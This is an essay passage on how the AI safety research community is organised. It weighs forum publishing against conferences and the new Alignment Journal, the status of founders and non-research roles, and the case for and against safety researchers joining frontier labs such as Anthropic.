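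Safety researchers built their own system of fellowships, donors and online forums. Many publish on LessWrong, a discussion site, or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023), an AI professor, urged safety researchers to submit their work to machine-learning conferences. Some had told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. He replied that they were failing to reach experts they had never met, just as those experts were becoming interested in safety. He suggested that funders could require work that outsiders can understand.

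Krueger also suspected that staying out of academic venues protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to approach the few people who know the subject and skilled outsiders are less likely to prove those researchers wrong. Others found this far-fetched, since anyone can read the forums for free. They thought a simpler explanation was that formatting papers and answering referees is tedious.

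One researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment said that preparing work for a conference could cut the amount of research some people do by half or more. He believed his ideas had reached far more neuroscientists through blog posts and direct conversations than they would have through journal papers. Another commenter replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only the burden on themselves will publish too little. The commenter also thought referees would quickly reject some forum work for repeating research its authors had never heard of.

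Speed is the best argument for the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and overworked referees increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Posting work on arXiv avoids the delay, although the site rejects some submissions that do not look like research papers.

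But a small community can also be misled by its own fashions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blamed the recent rush into one kind of interpretability research on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Language researchers complained that newcomers to the subject kept reinventing existing methods. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe noted that the subject also offered grants, students and "free pizza". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the safety research the article criticises.

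Joining a company does not guarantee freedom to publish either. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff examined papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to clear. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers.

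Academic venues have become more open to safety research. AAAI, a long-established AI conference, gave alignment a special track at its 2026 meeting. Most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences that year had no visible tie to established safety organisations. This supports Krueger's view that some people outside the community were interested, but it doesn't show that forum authors would have reached them by writing papers.

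*The Alignment Journal*, which is new, may provide better evidence. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, said in *An Alignment Journal* that they wanted taking part to be "credibly status-accruing", meaning it should help people's careers. They acknowledged that the journal could instead become a bottleneck for people chasing status. Its advisers include Tsimerman, whose Fields Medal lends the journal some prestige before it has published much, and Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training language models on human feedback. The journal said it would open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

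A second post, *An Alignment Journal*, describes the plan in more detail. The journal aims to match the prestige of machine-learning conferences and the speed of online reports. It will pay referees, publish a referee's summary with each accepted paper and give awards such as paper of the year. In one possible payment scheme, a referee would earn $600 for reviewing a 20-page paper a week early, or $1,500 for an excellent review two weeks early plus the summary.

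The organisers tried a simpler scheme at a 2025 conference, offering each referee up to $500. First reviews arrived promptly, but referees were slower to continue the discussion after the conference. The deadlines may have mattered more than the money, and the trial did not test whether prestige draws people into safety work.

The journal will have little effect on many kinds of safety research, because its editors want results that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. They will normally reject papers that only introduce a benchmark, for example. The journal plans to publish its review times, referees' workloads and authors' satisfaction. To find out whether the journal raises the standing of safety work, someone would also need to compare the later careers of authors whose papers it narrowly accepted with those of authors whose papers it narrowly rejected, as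 Miserocchi and colleagues did for ICLR.

### Founders and other low-status roles

Prestige also varies within safety work. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by an organiser of the MATS fellowship, argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who start organisations or training programmes. The author is a founder himself, and acknowledges the conflict of interest and that he lacks firm evidence for many of his claims.

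He thinks founders matter because each can create jobs for many researchers. By his estimate, the number of trained people working in the field grows by about 25% a year, which would make it six times as large after eight years. He wants it to grow tenfold to hundredfold in that time, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. He proposes more podcast interviews with founders, better career advice and grants specifically for new organisations.

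There also appears to be a shortage of people for roles outside research. Organisers of training programmes counted about seven fellowships for these roles and expected them to produce around 300 people in 2026, far fewer than from the research fellowships. They reported that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for managers and other generalists often attracted five or fewer. Low status could explain the shortage, but so could lower pay, the lack of a clear career path or employers' insistence on experience. Pay and access to good offices are also listed alongside status in the argument about founders.

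Critics replied that the best-known founders in AI safety started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, so more founders could mean more capabilities research. A company learns from its customers whether its products are good, but a safety organisation has no similar test of whether it has made AI safer. One critic expected inexperienced founders to end up selling training environments to the labs. The MATS organiser knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought helped.

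They also argued about whether growth had already lowered standards at MATS. One critic thought the typical participant had become worse, and claimed that half could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The organiser disputed this, and said mentors' ratings and coding scores had improved. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, but this did not persuade the critic, because a prestigious programme would attract more applicants whether or not they cared about safety. Coding scores cannot settle the argument either, because they measure a skill that capabilities teams want just as much.

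Recruiting for safety can also lead people into capabilities work. Someone who helped at safety recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 recalled a participant who seemed uninterested in safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

MATS could measure its own effect by following applicants it barely accepted and those it barely rejected for several years, then comparing what they worked on and who employed them. The Generator Residency offered 15 to 30 people three months of training for other roles in summer 2026. It aims to place most of those looking for jobs within a year of finishing, so the results are not due until 2027. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* also thought such programmes would take time to show results. Even a high placement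 rate would not prove that status was the problem, because the residency also provides training, money and contacts.

Dan Braun argued in *Dan Braun’s Shortform* that jobs and grants favour modest projects over ambitious ones. He wanted to honour people who had tried ambitious ideas that failed, as long as their work was unlikely to do harm. If such honours worked, researchers would probably attempt riskier projects.

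### Safety research at leading labs

Safety researchers can join companies that already have prestige and the strongest models, instead of building prestigious institutions of their own. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives scientific reasons for this approach. Some dangers may appear only in systems with close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as debate between models, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, they may need large models to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

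Supporters of the approach add that strong models attract talented people, some of whom then work on safety. Thariq Shihipar says he joined Anthropic because Claude Code astonished him, which shows that a capability can attract recruits, but he went to work on products. The argument holds only if the additional safety research outweighs how much these recruits and models advance capabilities.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety research on large models could speed up the development of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, and that it had delayed releasing the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, to use it for safety research. Critics point out that Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

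Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, still commits the company to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, a purpose it must balance against its shareholders' interests. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He wrote that the business plan centred on AI that helps to improve itself, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. The filing's tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe, because a prospectus has to appeal to investors, but the business plan is better evidence of what the company will ask them to do.

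In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers should stay away from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He doubted that they could find general ways to contain systems that other engineers kept making more complicated. Methods for inspecting and aligning models can also help companies build better products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones. Managers under competitive pressure can reassign safety staff to other work. Ellen also thought that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, influence politicians and win customers.

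Anthropic and Ellen agree that alignment research can be commercially useful. Anthropic argued that this gives companies a reason to invest in safety, while Ellen thought the research helped them expand a dangerous business.

Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, for listing jobs at these labs, including some outside safety. The organisation removed one listing he had flagged. A staff member replied that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers, and that the organisation had published articles about the risks. Ellen doubted that most people who clicked on the adverts had read those articles.

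Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turned down a lab job, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the company would become more careless. The commenter thought even a capabilities job could be useful, because managers may find it harder to dismiss warnings from an engineer than from someone whose job is to worry about safety. Ellen replied that individual decisions were the wrong thing to consider, and that if the whole safety community stopped recommending these jobs, the labs would lose the community's endorsement as well as a few employees.

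A lab could test part of Ellen's case by showing people, at random, one of two versions of an advert for capabilities jobs, only one of which described the lab's safety research. If that version attracted more or better applicants, the result would support his claim that safety research helps labs recruit for capabilities. To test the other side's claim, the lab could vary whether adverts for safety jobs mentioned its latest capability results.

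Researchers would have less scientific reason to join a lab if outsiders could study the same models. Access varies even inside the companies, and some employees told Transformer they had little more than academics do. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to host embedded evaluators, who would examine its systems from inside the company. If they had as much access as Anthropic's own researchers and were free to publish their findings, they could study frontier models without working for Anthropic.
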